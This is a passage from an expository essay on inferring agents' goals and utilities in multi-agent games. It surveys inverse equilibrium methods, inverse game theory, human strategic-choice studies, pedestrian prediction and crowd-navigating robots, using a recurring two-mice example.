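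Finally, the choice of baseline matters more in these models. In this game, the equilibrium forecast does no better than the forecast that a mouse simply prefers larger piles, because both put the probability of taking the larger pile at 5/7. The observer has to change the game to tell them apart, and some changes barely help. If the larger pile grows to 5 pieces, the equilibrium model predicts that a rational mouse will take it 87.5% of the time, and the simpler model predicts 86%. Removing the rival separates them more clearly, with predictions of 100% and 71%.

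## Inferring utilities from several agents at once

The equilibrium models described so far predict agents' joint behaviour from their utilities. An observer usually has the opposite problem of inferring unknown utilities from observed behaviour. This task is inverse reinforcement learning when there is one agent, and with several it requires finding a utility function for each agent under which their joint behaviour makes sense.

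### What one opponent can reveal

The simplest approach is to apply a one-agent method to each agent separately. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this recovers only the utility of each action averaged over the other agent's actions.

Take the two mice that choose between piles of 4 and 3 pieces. With β = 1, each takes the larger pile 60% of the time. To mouse a, the larger pile is worth 1 piece less than the smaller one when b is at the larger pile, and 2.5 pieces more when b is at the smaller one. The average is

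0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2.5 = 0.4,

and a's choices reveal nothing beyond this number. An observer who treats it as a fixed preference predicts that a will take the larger pile 60% of the time whatever b does. In fact, a would take it 27% of the time if b always did, and 92% of the time if b never did.

Letting a's utility depend on b's move doesn't solve the problem, because many different utilities average to 0.4. Suppose a likes company, so the larger pile is worth 2 more than the smaller one when b is there and 2 less when b isn't. The average is still 0.4, so a behaves the same way. But if b always took the larger pile, this mouse would join it 88% of the time. We can't distinguish the two kinds of mouse by collecting more data against the same b.

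Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, prove a result of this kind for a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds noisily to it. They construct a game in which the leader can't learn enough about the follower to choose well later if it sticks to one policy, whichever policy that is and however long it watches.

Their remedy is to vary the leader's policy. If we watch mouse a while b takes the larger pile 60% of the time, and then while b takes it 20% of the time, the averages are 0.4 and 1.8. From these we can recover the original values of −1 and 2.5 and predict how a would respond to any policy of b's. Bergerault and colleagues give an algorithm that picks informative policies for the leader. They show that its error roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples, and prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The algorithm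 assumes that the follower responds to each policy as if there were no later rounds, but a follower that knew why the leader was experimenting might have a reason to hide its preferences.

### Regret in place of expected utility

Often the observer can't control anyone's policy. For this case, *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) extends the one-agent method that MEG uses for its forecasts.

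The one-agent method looks for a forecast with the same expected utility as the observed agent. In a game, expected utility is a poor guide to how well an agent is choosing, since it also depends on what the others do. Waugh and colleagues use regret instead, which is how much an agent would gain on average by changing its behaviour while the others kept to theirs. If mouse a took pile y whenever it would have taken pile x, its regret would be

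r(x → y) = Σ σ(x, d_b) × [U_a(y, d_b) − U_a(x, d_b)],

where the sum is over b's moves d_b. The joint behaviour σ gives the probability of every combination of moves. It doesn't have to be a product of separate policies, because agents may coordinate, as drivers do at a traffic light.

The noisy mice are both at the larger pile 36% of the time and both at the smaller one 16% of the time. Each of the two ways of splitting up happens 24% of the time. Mouse a's regret for switching from the smaller pile to the larger is 0.24 × (−1) + 0.16 × 2.5 = 0.16 pieces. For the opposite switch it is 0.36 × 1 + 0.24 × (−2.5) = −0.24, so the mouse would get less food on average by making that switch.

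Joint behaviour is a correlated equilibrium if no agent has positive regret for any rule that replaces some of its actions with others. It is an ε-correlated equilibrium if no agent would gain more than ε from any such rule. The noisy mice's behaviour is a 0.16-correlated equilibrium. In the earlier example, where a mediator flips a coin to send the mice to different piles, a mouse's regrets are −1.25 and −0.5, so following the coin is a correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents choose independently.

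### The inverse equilibrium method

Waugh and colleagues assume that an agent's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, with the same unknown weights for every agent. Describing the mice's utility takes only one feature, the number of pieces eaten, and its weight could be positive or negative.

Since the weights are unknown, the forecast must be at least as stable as the observed behaviour under every choice of weights, meaning that its largest regret must be no larger than the largest observed regret. Waugh and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when each regret in the forecast, measured feature by feature, is a weighted average of the observed regrets. With one feature, every regret in the forecast must lie between the smallest and largest observed values, here −0.24 and 0.16. Two mice that flip coins have a regret of 0.375 for switching to the larger pile, so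 the constraint rules out uniform guessing.

Many forecasts usually remain, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy. For the noisy mice, this forecast is 36%, 24%, 24% and 16%, which is exactly what they do. In general it has the form

P(outcome) ∝ exp(−Σ θ_f · r_f(outcome)),

where the sum is over possible switches f, and r_f is what the agent concerned would have gained by switching in that outcome. Outcomes that agents would regret therefore get low probabilities. The multipliers θ do the work that β does for a single agent, but there is a set of them for each switch. Waugh and colleagues interpret them as utility weights and average them to estimate what the agents want. As in the one-agent method, the forecast has the best worst-case log score of all those that meet the constraints.

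Low regret doesn't capture everything about how agents behave. The mice that follow the mediator's coin always go to different piles and eat all 7 pieces between them. Their regrets range from −1.25 to 0 (the regret of never switching), but in the most random forecast within that range, they go to different piles only 61% of the time. In a longer version of *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2018) suggest also matching each agent's expected features in such cases, as the one-agent method does. If each mouse must get 3.5 pieces on average, the coin's arrangement is the only possible forecast.

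The method doesn't need much data, because the observer has to estimate only the regrets, not the probability of every outcome. Suppose seven drivers each choose one of four routes, and four features matter to them. There are 16,384 outcomes but only 84 possible switches. The bound in the 2011 paper implies that about 1,900 observations are enough to estimate every regret to within a tenth of its largest possible size, with 95% probability. With 14 drivers, the number of outcomes rises to 268 million, but the number of observations needed rises only to about 2,040.

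### Drivers, students and hotels

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on simulated drivers in a game of this size. The drivers' utilities depended mainly on travel time and slightly on fuel, and the drivers followed a correlated equilibrium that was good for them as a group. The method came close to its best performance after 16 observations and predicted better than logistic regression or a one-agent entropy method fitted to each driver. Counting how often each outcome occurred gave better predictions only after about 10,000 observations.

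They then changed the game and used the utilities learned from the original game to predict the new behaviour. The table gives the log loss, the negative of the log score, so lower is better.

| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.18 | 3.09 |
| An eighth driver | 4.06 | 3.48 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.50 | 3.14 |
| Roadworks | 3.35 | 2.97 |

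A perfect forecast would have a loss of about 2.7. The paper reports a loss of about 6.8 for uniform guessing, which is puzzling because a uniform guess among 16,384 outcomes should have a loss of 14 bits. The losses may refer to something coarser than full outcomes, but the ranking is clear. The table doesn't show how a one-agent method would have performed under the changes, because Waugh and colleagues left it out of this comparison.

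The longer version adds two tests on real behaviour. In one, Harvard students played a game in which four players decided at the same time whether to enter a market, and the payoff from entering fell as more players entered. The data contain 30,000 observations. When the only feature was a player's expected payoff, the inverse equilibrium method beat logistic regression at every sample size. Logistic regression here is equivalent to a one-agent entropy method that adds up all four players' utilities, so it treats rivals as a team.

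The gap narrowed when Waugh and colleagues added features that summarised earlier rounds, such as how often players had entered. Logistic regression did better with little data, and the inverse equilibrium method did better with more. A record of the other players' past behaviour can apparently replace much of an equilibrium model, at least while their behaviour stays similar.

The other test used 15 years of quarterly tax records from 40 counties in Texas. Each quarter, six mid-scale hotel chains could open a hotel, close one or do nothing. More than 80% of the time none of them acted. The table shows how much each model improved on a forecast based only on how common each outcome was.

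| Model | All quarters | Quarters in which a chain acted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| One-agent entropy method | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Inverse equilibrium method | 6.3% | 6.3% |

All three models predicted equally well whether any chain would act, but they differed in how well they predicted which one would. The one-agent method achieved about two thirds of the full method's improvement. The improvements were small, since 6.3% is about 0.1 bits per quarter. The first and last rows give the cleanest comparison, because the inverse equilibrium method used the same features as logistic regression and added regret.

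### Easier to explain than to compute

Finding a Nash equilibrium can be intractable even when everyone's utilities are known. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, show that the inverse problem of inferring utilities from behaviour is often easy. Once we know the joint behaviour, each regret is a sum of unknown utilities multiplied by known probabilities. Requiring every regret to be zero or less therefore gives a set of linear inequalities, which standard algorithms can solve quickly.

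The remaining difficulty is that a utility function may need a separate number for every outcome. Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid this in games with a compact description. For example, if the delay on a road depends only on how many drivers use it, 70 numbers describe all the delays for seven drivers and ten roads. They prove that an observer can find suitable utilities in polynomial time in this and several other common kinds of game.

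This assumes that the observer knows the structure of the game, including which agents affect which. If the observer has to infer the structure too, the problem is NP-hard. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a set of observed games, one for each clause. In each game, one of three players is connected to a fourth, and the observer has to work out which. The connected player stands for the part of the clause that is true, so utilities that fit all the games exist only if the puzzle has a solution. An observer who isn't sure which other agents can be left out may therefore face a much harder problem than one who knows.

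### When the agents aren't quite in equilibrium

Real agents make mistakes and observers make measurement errors, so there may be no sensible utilities that fit the data exactly. In *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022) look for utilities that minimize the largest violation of rationality, and return all the utilities that achieve this minimum. Their method also works when agents are still adjusting to each other. It then assumes only that each agent's next action is roughly as good as repeating its last one, given what the others have just done. They applied it to historical advertising spending by Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

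Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, instead add up how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own action, and choose the utilities that minimize the average of this total. When utilities are weighted sums of features, the total is a convex function of the weights, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum. To evaluate the total, the observer needs to compute only each agent's best response to what the others did, not an equilibrium.

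A small loss is useful only if the fitted model also predicts well. Feik and colleagues prove that

(μ − L/2) × prediction error ≤ loss ≤ older loss.

The prediction error is the squared distance between the observed actions and the nearest equilibrium of the fitted model. The older loss measures how far the observed actions are from satisfying the slope conditions for an equilibrium. L limits how sharply an agent's own utility can curve, and μ measures how strongly the game as a whole pulls agents towards a single equilibrium. If μ is more than half of L, reducing the loss to zero also reduces the prediction error to zero.

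The test used 50 simulated games in which 20 firms decided how much to sell in up to seven markets. With almost no noise, both methods made nearly perfect predictions. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the observed actions, the older method's errors rose sharply, while the new method's rose slowly. With noisy data, extra observations made the older method's predictions worse and the new method's better.

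These advantages don't carry over to the two mice. A mouse's expected utility is linear in the probability that it takes the larger pile, and Feik and colleagues prove that the two losses are identical for such utilities. The guarantee doesn't apply either, because it requires a game with only one equilibrium and the mice's game has three. The simulations also used a model of the right form, so they show how robust the method is to noise but not to wrong assumptions about what firms care about.

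### Many utilities for the same play

As with one agent, constant utilities make any behaviour rational, and rescaling utilities doesn't change which behaviour is rational. Kuleshov and Schrijvers, and Feik and colleagues, fix the scale by requiring the weights to add up to 1.

Games introduce further ambiguities. We can add any function of agent b's action to agent a's utility without changing a's incentives, since a can't affect the added term through its own action. For example, we can't tell from any record of their simultaneous choices whether a is pleased when b takes the larger pile.

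More seriously, utilities that fit one equilibrium can describe very different games. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. In the usual version, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt stags and also for both to hunt hares. If we see both hunt stags, we learn only that neither would prefer to switch to hares while the other hunts stags. The other payoffs could be anything. In one game that fits, hunting stags is best whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hares is no longer an equilibrium. In another, it is also an equilibrium for one to hunt stags and the other hares.

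When one agent faces a fixed environment, all its optimal policies have the same expected utility, so it matters less which one we observe. But different equilibria of the same game can leave the agents much better or worse off. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose choosing utilities under which every equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium, but the observer would have to know all the original equilibria.

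As a more practical solution, they assume that agents are in a quantal response equilibrium. They say this makes the equilibrium unique, but that is true only if the agents are noisy enough, as the game with two piles showed.

The assumption does help when some agents' choices are noisier than others'. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one hunter chooses stags 78% of the time and the other 89%, and the observer knows how noisy each hunter is and that their payoffs are symmetric. The hunters therefore have the same utilities but respond to different opponents. As with the two versions of b, this gives two equations, which we can solve to find that stags are better by 3 if the other hunter chooses stags and hares are better by 1 if the other chooses hares. Two equally noisy hunters with the same policy would give only one equation.

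In *Inverse Game Theory: An Incenter-Based Approach*, Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025) choose a point in the middle of the set of utilities that fit the observed behaviour, because it is the most robust to changes in that behaviour. This gives a single answer, but the agents' real utilities could be anywhere in the set. Feik and colleagues note that their own method may similarly predict perfectly with the wrong weights.

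The answer also depends on how the observer thinks the agents take account of each other. Suppose we know that the smaller pile is worth 3 to each mouse and want to infer the value of the larger one. Each mouse takes the larger pile with probability 5/7, and if both choose the same pile, they split it.

| Assumption about the mice | Inferred value of the larger pile | Prediction if the rival leaves: takes the larger pile |
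|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 4.0 | 100% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with β = 1 | 5.4 | 92% |
| β = 1, and each expects its rival to flip a coin | 4.2 | 77% |
| β = 1, and each ignores its rival | 3.9 | 71% |

All four rows fit the observed behaviour perfectly, with inferred values ranging from 3.9 to 5.4. If the pile really has 4 pieces and the mice care only about food, the first row could give the most accurate value and the last could nearly give it, yet these two rows differ most in their predictions.

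### What a score in games would measure

These ambiguities affect any attempt to extend MEG to games by searching for the utilities with the highest score. If a mouse's utility can depend arbitrarily on its own moves, we can again use MacDermott and colleagues' trick of setting an agent's utilities to the log of its own probabilities. With β = 1, this makes any pair of independent policies a quantal response equilibrium, so the score measures only how predictable the mice are. We can again fix this by limiting what the utility function can depend on, for example to the food each mouse eats.

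The score also depends on which constraints define the forecast. For the two mice that follow the mediator's coin, the forecast based on regret gains 0.21 nats per round over uniform guessing, and the one that also matches expected utility gains 0.69. Neither gain can be attributed to either mouse alone, because only the combination of their moves is predictable.

Even an accurate score may not identify a goal. When b takes the larger pile 60% of the time, the hypotheses that mouse a wants food and that it wants company both score 0.02 nats. To separate them, the observer can also watch a with a second version of b that always takes the larger pile, and fit one β to both situations. If a wants food, the food hypothesis now scores an average of 0.07 nats per choice. The company hypothesis scores 0.04, but only with a negative β, which means that the mouse avoids company. If the observer fitted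 a separate β to each situation and ignored its sign, the two hypotheses would still tie.

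## How much prediction suffers when mutual influence is left out

Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measure which ignores other agents' decisions is bound to fail at predicting behaviour. They support this with the example of the two mice but give no data. Economists, psychologists and roboticists have compared forecasts that include other agents with forecasts that leave them out. Depending on the setting, leaving them out makes no difference or doubles the error.

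These comparisons test the two independence assumptions, but none tests MEG itself or involves language model agents. An observer can drop outcome independence by including other agents' positions, moves or payoffs in the forecast. To drop policy independence, the observer also has to model how the other agents respond, which takes the most work.

### Games that people play once

*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled ten sets of experiments in which people played two-player games for money. The data cover 142 games and 13,863 choices, mostly among three actions. Wright and Leyton-Brown fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the remaining games. The baseline was uniform guessing, as in MEG.

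Their simplest model has only levels 0 and 1 of a cognitive hierarchy. Level 0 players choose at random, and level 1 players respond, with some noise, to an opponent they assume chooses at random. This model accounts for how the opponent's moves affect a player's payoff, but its players don't expect the opponent to have a goal. Other versions add players who expect their opponents to have goals.

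| Highest level in the model | Gain over guessing (nats per choice) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 |
| 2 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.183 |
| 4 | 0.184 |
| 7 | 0.185 |

(The paper gives the gain for a whole test set as a power of ten, from 10<sup>87</sup> to 10<sup>111</sup>. The table spreads it over the roughly 1,390 choices in a test set.)

A model that treats the opponent as a die achieves 78% of the best gain in the table. Adding level 2 recovers most of the rest, and everything above level 3 adds less than 1%. For games like these, an observer's model can stop after two or three levels.

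The loss is so modest partly because few people seem to think about their opponent's reasoning. In the two-parameter model that Wright and Leyton-Brown recommend, the best fit puts 33% of people at level 0, 37% at level 1 and only 31% at higher levels. Modelling people's mistakes correctly matters about as much as modelling their reasoning about each other. A model whose players reason about each other but don't make fewer mistakes when a mistake would lose them more scored about 10<sup>90</sup>, hardly better than the level-1 model.

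Including mutual influence can also make predictions worse if the model exaggerates how well people respond to each other. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore mixed the equilibrium with random choices, which accounted for well over half of the behaviour in the best fit. On all but two of the datasets, this mixture still predicted worse than all five behavioural models they started with. Equilibrium may do better when people play the same game repeatedly and have time to adjust.

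### A larger set of games

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, ran a much larger experiment of the same kind. They generated 2,416 games with two actions per player and collected 93,460 choices. Each participant played 20 games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the choices from the payoffs. They then measured how much better the network predicted than guessing, and what fraction of that improvement each simpler model achieved.

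| How the model describes a player | Same noise in every game | Noise depends on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to a random opponent | 82% | 91% |
| Responds to an opponent who also responds, and who is as noisy as the player | 79% | 87% |
| The same, but the player may misjudge how noisy the opponent is | 86% | 96% |

The 79% comes from the 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues, which lists more models. From the squared errors in its table, we can work out how far a typical prediction was from the real share of people choosing an action. Modelling the opponent's response reduced this error from 14.8 to 13.5 percentage points when the noise was the same in every game, and from 12.0 to 10.4 when it depended on the game. Guessing was off by 29.6 points and the neural network by 8.5.

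In the middle row, modelling the opponent's response made the predictions worse than treating the opponent as random. The predictions improved only when the model allowed players to believe that their opponents were noisier than themselves. In the fitted version, the parameter that plays the role of β averaged 9.28 for the players and 1.09 for their beliefs about their opponents, so participants behaved as if other people barely responded to payoffs. Assuming that agents understand each other perfectly can therefore give worse predictions than assuming that they don't think about each other at all.

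Letting the noise vary from game to game improved prediction more than modelling the opponent did. People chose less consistently in games that were harder to work out, and a single β can't represent that variation. MEG has the same limitation because it uses one β for everything an agent does.

Nash equilibrium achieved only 22%. By squared error it was worse than guessing, because it often predicted an action with certainty and was wrong.

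The average gain from modelling the opponent probably understates how much it helps in some games. The set includes games in which one action is best whatever the opponent does, so a player has no need to predict anything. Zhu and colleagues also excluded games with no equilibrium in fixed actions, such as those in which one player wants the two actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In those games, each player's best action always depends on the other's.

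### Seeing the other player's payoffs without responding to them

In both studies, the models with a random opponent use only a player's own payoffs. In *ElementaryNet*, D'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) used 26,553 choices in 366 games to test whether a flexible predictor that is also given the opponent's payoffs can do without a model of the opponent's choice.

D'Eon and colleagues built a neural network that takes both players' payoffs as input but can't use them to reason strategically. A first step compresses the two payoffs for each outcome into one number, such as their sum or difference, before the main part of the network processes them. If the sum is 7, the main part can't distinguish an outcome where the player gets 4 and the opponent 3 from one where the player gets nothing and the opponent 7. The full model averages the predictions of several such networks, each of which compresses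 the payoffs differently. D'Eon and colleagues prove that this design can't both work out what the opponent will do, which requires the opponent's payoffs, and choose a good reply, which requires the player's own.

On its own, the network predicted worse than a cognitive hierarchy model with two parameters, although it had far more parameters and more information. The researchers then added a group of players who respond noisily to the network's prediction of what their opponent will do. With this addition, it predicted about as well as GameNet, one of the best existing predictors of play in such games. Adding a second or third level of reasoning made its predictions substantially worse, perhaps because the extra flexibility led to overfitting.

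The added players respond to an opponent who follows rules such as going for the largest payoff in the game, without responding to anyone else. In this experiment it was therefore essential to drop outcome independence and give the player a sensible forecast of the opponent's move, but the forecast didn't need to include the opponent reasoning about the player in turn. This may also explain why level 2 helps so much in the older data, since level-2 players are the first to imagine an opponent who doesn't simply choose at random.

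A model can make predictions that reflect strategic reasoning even when its design leaves such reasoning out. D'Eon and colleagues show that the part of GameNet meant to describe people who don't reason about others can learn strategic reasoning. With the right weights, it can identify the action with the highest possible payoff for the opponent and favour the best reply to it. Used alone, this part predicted about as well as a good traditional model with explicit strategic reasoning.

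### Help or hinder

The games show how well a model predicts choices when the observer knows the payoffs. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) studied the reverse problem of inferring what an agent wants, when that agent may want something for another agent.

Twenty adults watched short animations of two figures in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small figure's goal was to reach one of these, and about 40% of its moves failed. The large figure could push the small one, and in half of the scenarios it could also move a boulder. Its goal was to reach the flower, reach the tree, help the small figure or hinder it. The researchers paused each of the 24 scenarios at four points and asked the viewers what each figure was trying to do.

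They compared the answers with two models. The cue model uses ten visual measurements, including the distance between the figures and the small figure's distance from the flower and the tree. The planning model assumes that the large figure chooses its moves noisily to maximise

ρ × (expected reward of the small figure) − (cost of moving),

where ρ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. To calculate the expected reward, the large figure predicts what the small one will do to reach its goal. The planning model then infers the goal from the moves, as in inverse reinforcement learning. Both models know where the other figure is, but only the planning model treats it as trying to get somewhere.

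| Judgment | Cue model | Planning model |
|---|---|---|
| The large figure wants the flower | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| It wants the tree | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| It is helping | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| It is hindering | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Helping rather than hindering | 0.44 | 0.73 |

For goals that don't involve the other figure, the simpler cue model did slightly better than the planning model. The two were equally good at telling whether the large figure's goal involved the small one (both correlated 0.84 with viewers' judgments). They differed in telling helping from hindering, because the same movement can serve either goal. For example, moving next to the small figure may be the start of a push towards the flower, or may block the way to it. In one scenario, the large figure stepped into the small one's path. Viewers took this as strong evidence of hindering and the planning model's inferences agreed, but the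 cue model still couldn't distinguish hindering from helping eight frames later.

The cue model also transferred badly. When fitted to the scenarios without a boulder, it had a correlation of only 0.42 with judgments of the scenarios with one, and the reverse test gave 0.36. A cue such as "the large figure is getting closer" means something different when the large figure can help by going away to move a boulder.

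These results concern what people believe about agents, and don't show that the planning model would better predict the large figure's next move. The experiment also doesn't test mutual influence. In the planning model, the small figure treats the large one as moving more or less at random, so its policy doesn't depend on the large one's plans. The large figure therefore faces a single-agent problem with the small one in its environment, and MEG could score helping as a goal if the observer included the small figure's success among the targets.

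### Pedestrians who hardly notice each other

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) found in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* that a forecast of one person's path did not need to take other pedestrians into account, even though people on a busy pavement affect each other.

One study used recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses and shopping streets. Each model was given 3.2 seconds of a person's path and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The simplest model, which assumes that people keep walking in the same direction at the same speed, was off by 0.39 metres on average. SR-LSTM, a neural network that takes account of nearby pedestrians, was off by 0.45 metres on average and was worse in all five places.

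That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of neighbours, because the two models differ in other ways. In particular, the researchers trained the networks on four places and tested them on the fifth, and found that the networks learned which way people tended to walk in the training scenes. SR-LSTM did especially badly outside one hotel, where most people walked at right angles to the usual direction elsewhere. But Schöller and colleagues also report that giving a network the paths of neighbouring pedestrians made its predictions worse.

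In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) made a cleaner comparison. They took predictors that already used neighbours, cut the connections to them and measured how much worse the predictions became. The table shows the average error of one predictor, Trajectron++, in units that differ between datasets.

| Data | With neighbours | Without neighbours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
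| Pedestrians (the same recordings) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 3% |
| People and vehicles on the Stanford campus | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0% |
| City traffic | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0% |
| NBA basketball | 4.86 | 6.62 | 36% |

On the first three datasets, real neighbours hardly helped the predictor, and were no more useful than strangers copied in from another time or place. In basketball, neighbours mattered a great deal. For a version of Trajectron++ that learns a separate connection to each player, removing the neighbours raised the error in the final position from 5.2 to 11.2. But the effect varied between scenes. In one scene, a player's own past movement was almost enough for the prediction, while in a counter-attack three other players and the ball mattered more. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) reports a similar result with a different predictor. It breaks several predictions down by what contributed to them,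 and surrounding people contributed most in an example from the NBA.

A small effect in such a test can mean that neighbours don't matter or that the model never learned how they do. Makansi and colleagues make this point, and the models are now several years old, so better predictors may show a larger effect on the same recordings. The basketball figures could overstate the effect, because the researchers removed the neighbours from a model that had learned to rely on them. A model trained without them from the start might have predicted better.

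A forecast that leaves out neighbours can still be good, partly because people have often adjusted to each other before the recording starts. Someone who has changed course to avoid a group is already walking along the new course, so a forecast that continues their last movement includes the group's effect.

### Robots that wait for a gap

A robot crossing the same pavement faces a different problem, because people will also react to the robot. Suppose two people are walking towards it side by side, 60 centimetres apart, and it needs 80 centimetres to get through. If the robot forecasts that they will keep walking straight, it finds no gap wide enough and stops. If it had kept going slowly, each of them would probably have moved over by 10 centimetres. But because it stops, they walk straight on, and the forecast looks correct.

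In a dense enough crowd, the predicted movements of pedestrians cover every path, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem in 2010. One cause is uncertainty, since a cautious robot avoids everywhere that each person might go. But better forecasts of individual people don't solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an earlier argument that a robot could know exactly where everyone would otherwise walk and still freeze, unless it modeled how people cooperate with it.

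The robot wrongly assumes policy independence, so its forecast, which is correct for its current policy, is wrong for the one it is considering. The proposer's observer made the same kind of mistake earlier by assuming how the responder would treat an offer nobody had made.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2013) used 488 runs with a real robot to measure the effect of leaving out mutual influence. One planner predicted people's movements without accounting for cooperation. Another, based on interacting Gaussian processes, predicted the robot's path and the pedestrians' paths jointly, with each making room for the others. The first planner behaved unsafely more than twice as often as the second, and more than three times as often as an extended version of the second that also allowed for several possible goals for each person. With about one person per square metre, the extended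 version did about as well as a human operating the robot by remote control.

The joint model greatly improved the robot's behaviour, and modelling people's goals improved it further. The figures don't measure how accurately the robot predicted anyone's path, and the planners may have differed in more than cooperation. Still, the noncooperative planner used for comparison was among the best of its time.

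The harm from leaving out mutual influence depends on how crowded the place is. In the same trials, a simpler planner that only reacts to obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that complete freezing is only the extreme case. It cites earlier work in which performance was already three times worse at densities of 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre. A robot at these densities may creep along too cautiously or push into a stream of people too fast.

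Robot designers still use forecasts that leave out how people respond to the robot. The planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) forecasts that a pedestrian on a straight path will keep the same velocity and that one walking in a circle will keep circling. Neither formula includes the robot's actions. Because each forecast starts from the pedestrian's observed position and velocity, the planner can account for someone who has already stepped aside, but it can't predict that they would step aside if the robot moved forward.

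The pedestrian results, which suggest that we can ignore interactions, are therefore compatible with the robot results, which suggest that we can't. The forecaster had no effect on the people in the recordings. In the crowd trials, the robot used its forecast to choose its actions, which changed what people did.

### When the cost is large

The game with piles of 4 and 3 pieces shows why leaving out a rival can be harmless after one change and costly after another. Take the earlier equilibrium in which both mice have a β of 2 and choose the larger pile 64% of the time. One observer leaves b out and supposes that a simply prefers larger piles. Another includes b but keeps its policy fixed at 64% for as long as it is there. Both fit a's past behaviour perfectly. The table shows what they predict after two different changes. (The numbers are calculated here.)

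| What changes | How often a takes the larger pile | Prediction with b left out | Prediction with b's policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| b leaves | 88% | 64% | 88% |
| The larger pile grows from 4 pieces to 6 | 83% | 84% | 96% |

When b leaves, the observer who ignored b predicts better than guessing by 0.17 nats per choice, and the observer who took b into account does so by 0.33 nats. Ignoring b loses about half of the possible gain.

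When the pile grows, the observer who ignored b predicts better than the one who fixed b's policy. Both mice now want the larger pile more, and b takes it more often, which makes it less attractive to a. The observer who fixed b's policy misses this. The observer who ignored b estimated too low a β because of the competition, but the competition continues after the pile grows, so the low β still accounts for it, much as a pedestrian's current direction already reflects the people nearby. Including another agent in a model without its response can therefore be worse than leaving it out, as it was when the robot treated people as moving obstacles that would never give way.

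These results depend on how strongly the agents affect each other. If someone kept topping up the piles, so that sharing one reduced a mouse's meal by only 5%, mouse a would take the larger pile 85% of the time with b there and 88% without it. An observer who had ignored b would then lose only 0.005 nats per choice when b left, compared with 0.15 in the original game. Most pedestrians seem closer to this case, and basketball players to the original one.

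How much prediction suffers also depends on whether the other agents can respond to the one we want to predict. In the experiments with one-shot games, they couldn't, because each player faced a stranger who chose at the same moment and would never meet them again. Nothing one player did could change anyone else's policy, so policy independence was close to true, and the only question was how much thought players gave to their opponents. It is therefore risky to assume that the losses would be as modest for agents that deal with each other repeatedly. People in a crowd respond to a robot within seconds, and the same assumption led to larger losses there.

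To test Rajcic and Søgaard's claim about MEG, one would have to fit a utility function and β to an agent among others, once with the other agents in the model and once without, and then change or remove those agents.

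## When a group can be treated as one agent

Every model so far that includes mutual influence keeps the agents separate and describes how each one responds to the others. An observer could instead treat the whole group as one agent, with the influence between members as part of its internal workings. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, proposes a test for when this is justified, which applies Dennett's intentional stance to groups. A group counts as a collective agent if a simpler model, in which the group is one rational agent, correctly predicts what it does.

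The predictions must also hold under interventions. For example, the two mice let a mediator's coin decide which of them gets the pile of 4 pieces and which gets the pile of 3. They always split up and eat all 7 pieces, as one agent that wants as much food as possible would. They still split up and eat everything if the larger pile grows to 5 pieces. But if it grows to 8, the mouse assigned the pile of 3 can get 4 pieces by joining the other mouse, so it ignores the coin and leaves the smaller pile uneaten. The one-agent model therefore fails after this change, even though it fitted the original behaviour perfectly.

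### Summaries that survive interventions

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a simple causal model can replace a detailed one. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a gas. To predict the effect of heating it, we could work out how every particle moves and then calculate the new temperature and pressure, or reason about temperature and pressure directly. Both methods give the same answer, so these two numbers are a good summary of the particles.

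Total cholesterol is a bad summary because one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it. A diet that increases either type increases the total, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which type rises. Rubenstein and colleagues use this to explain why early studies of cholesterol contradicted each other.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the test as two routes that must end at the same place. One route works out the effects of an intervention in the detailed model and then summarises them. The other translates the intervention into the simple model and works out its effects there. In symbols,

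P_detailed(τ(outcome) after i) = P_simple(outcome after ω(i)),

where i is the intervention, τ summarises outcomes and ω translates interventions.

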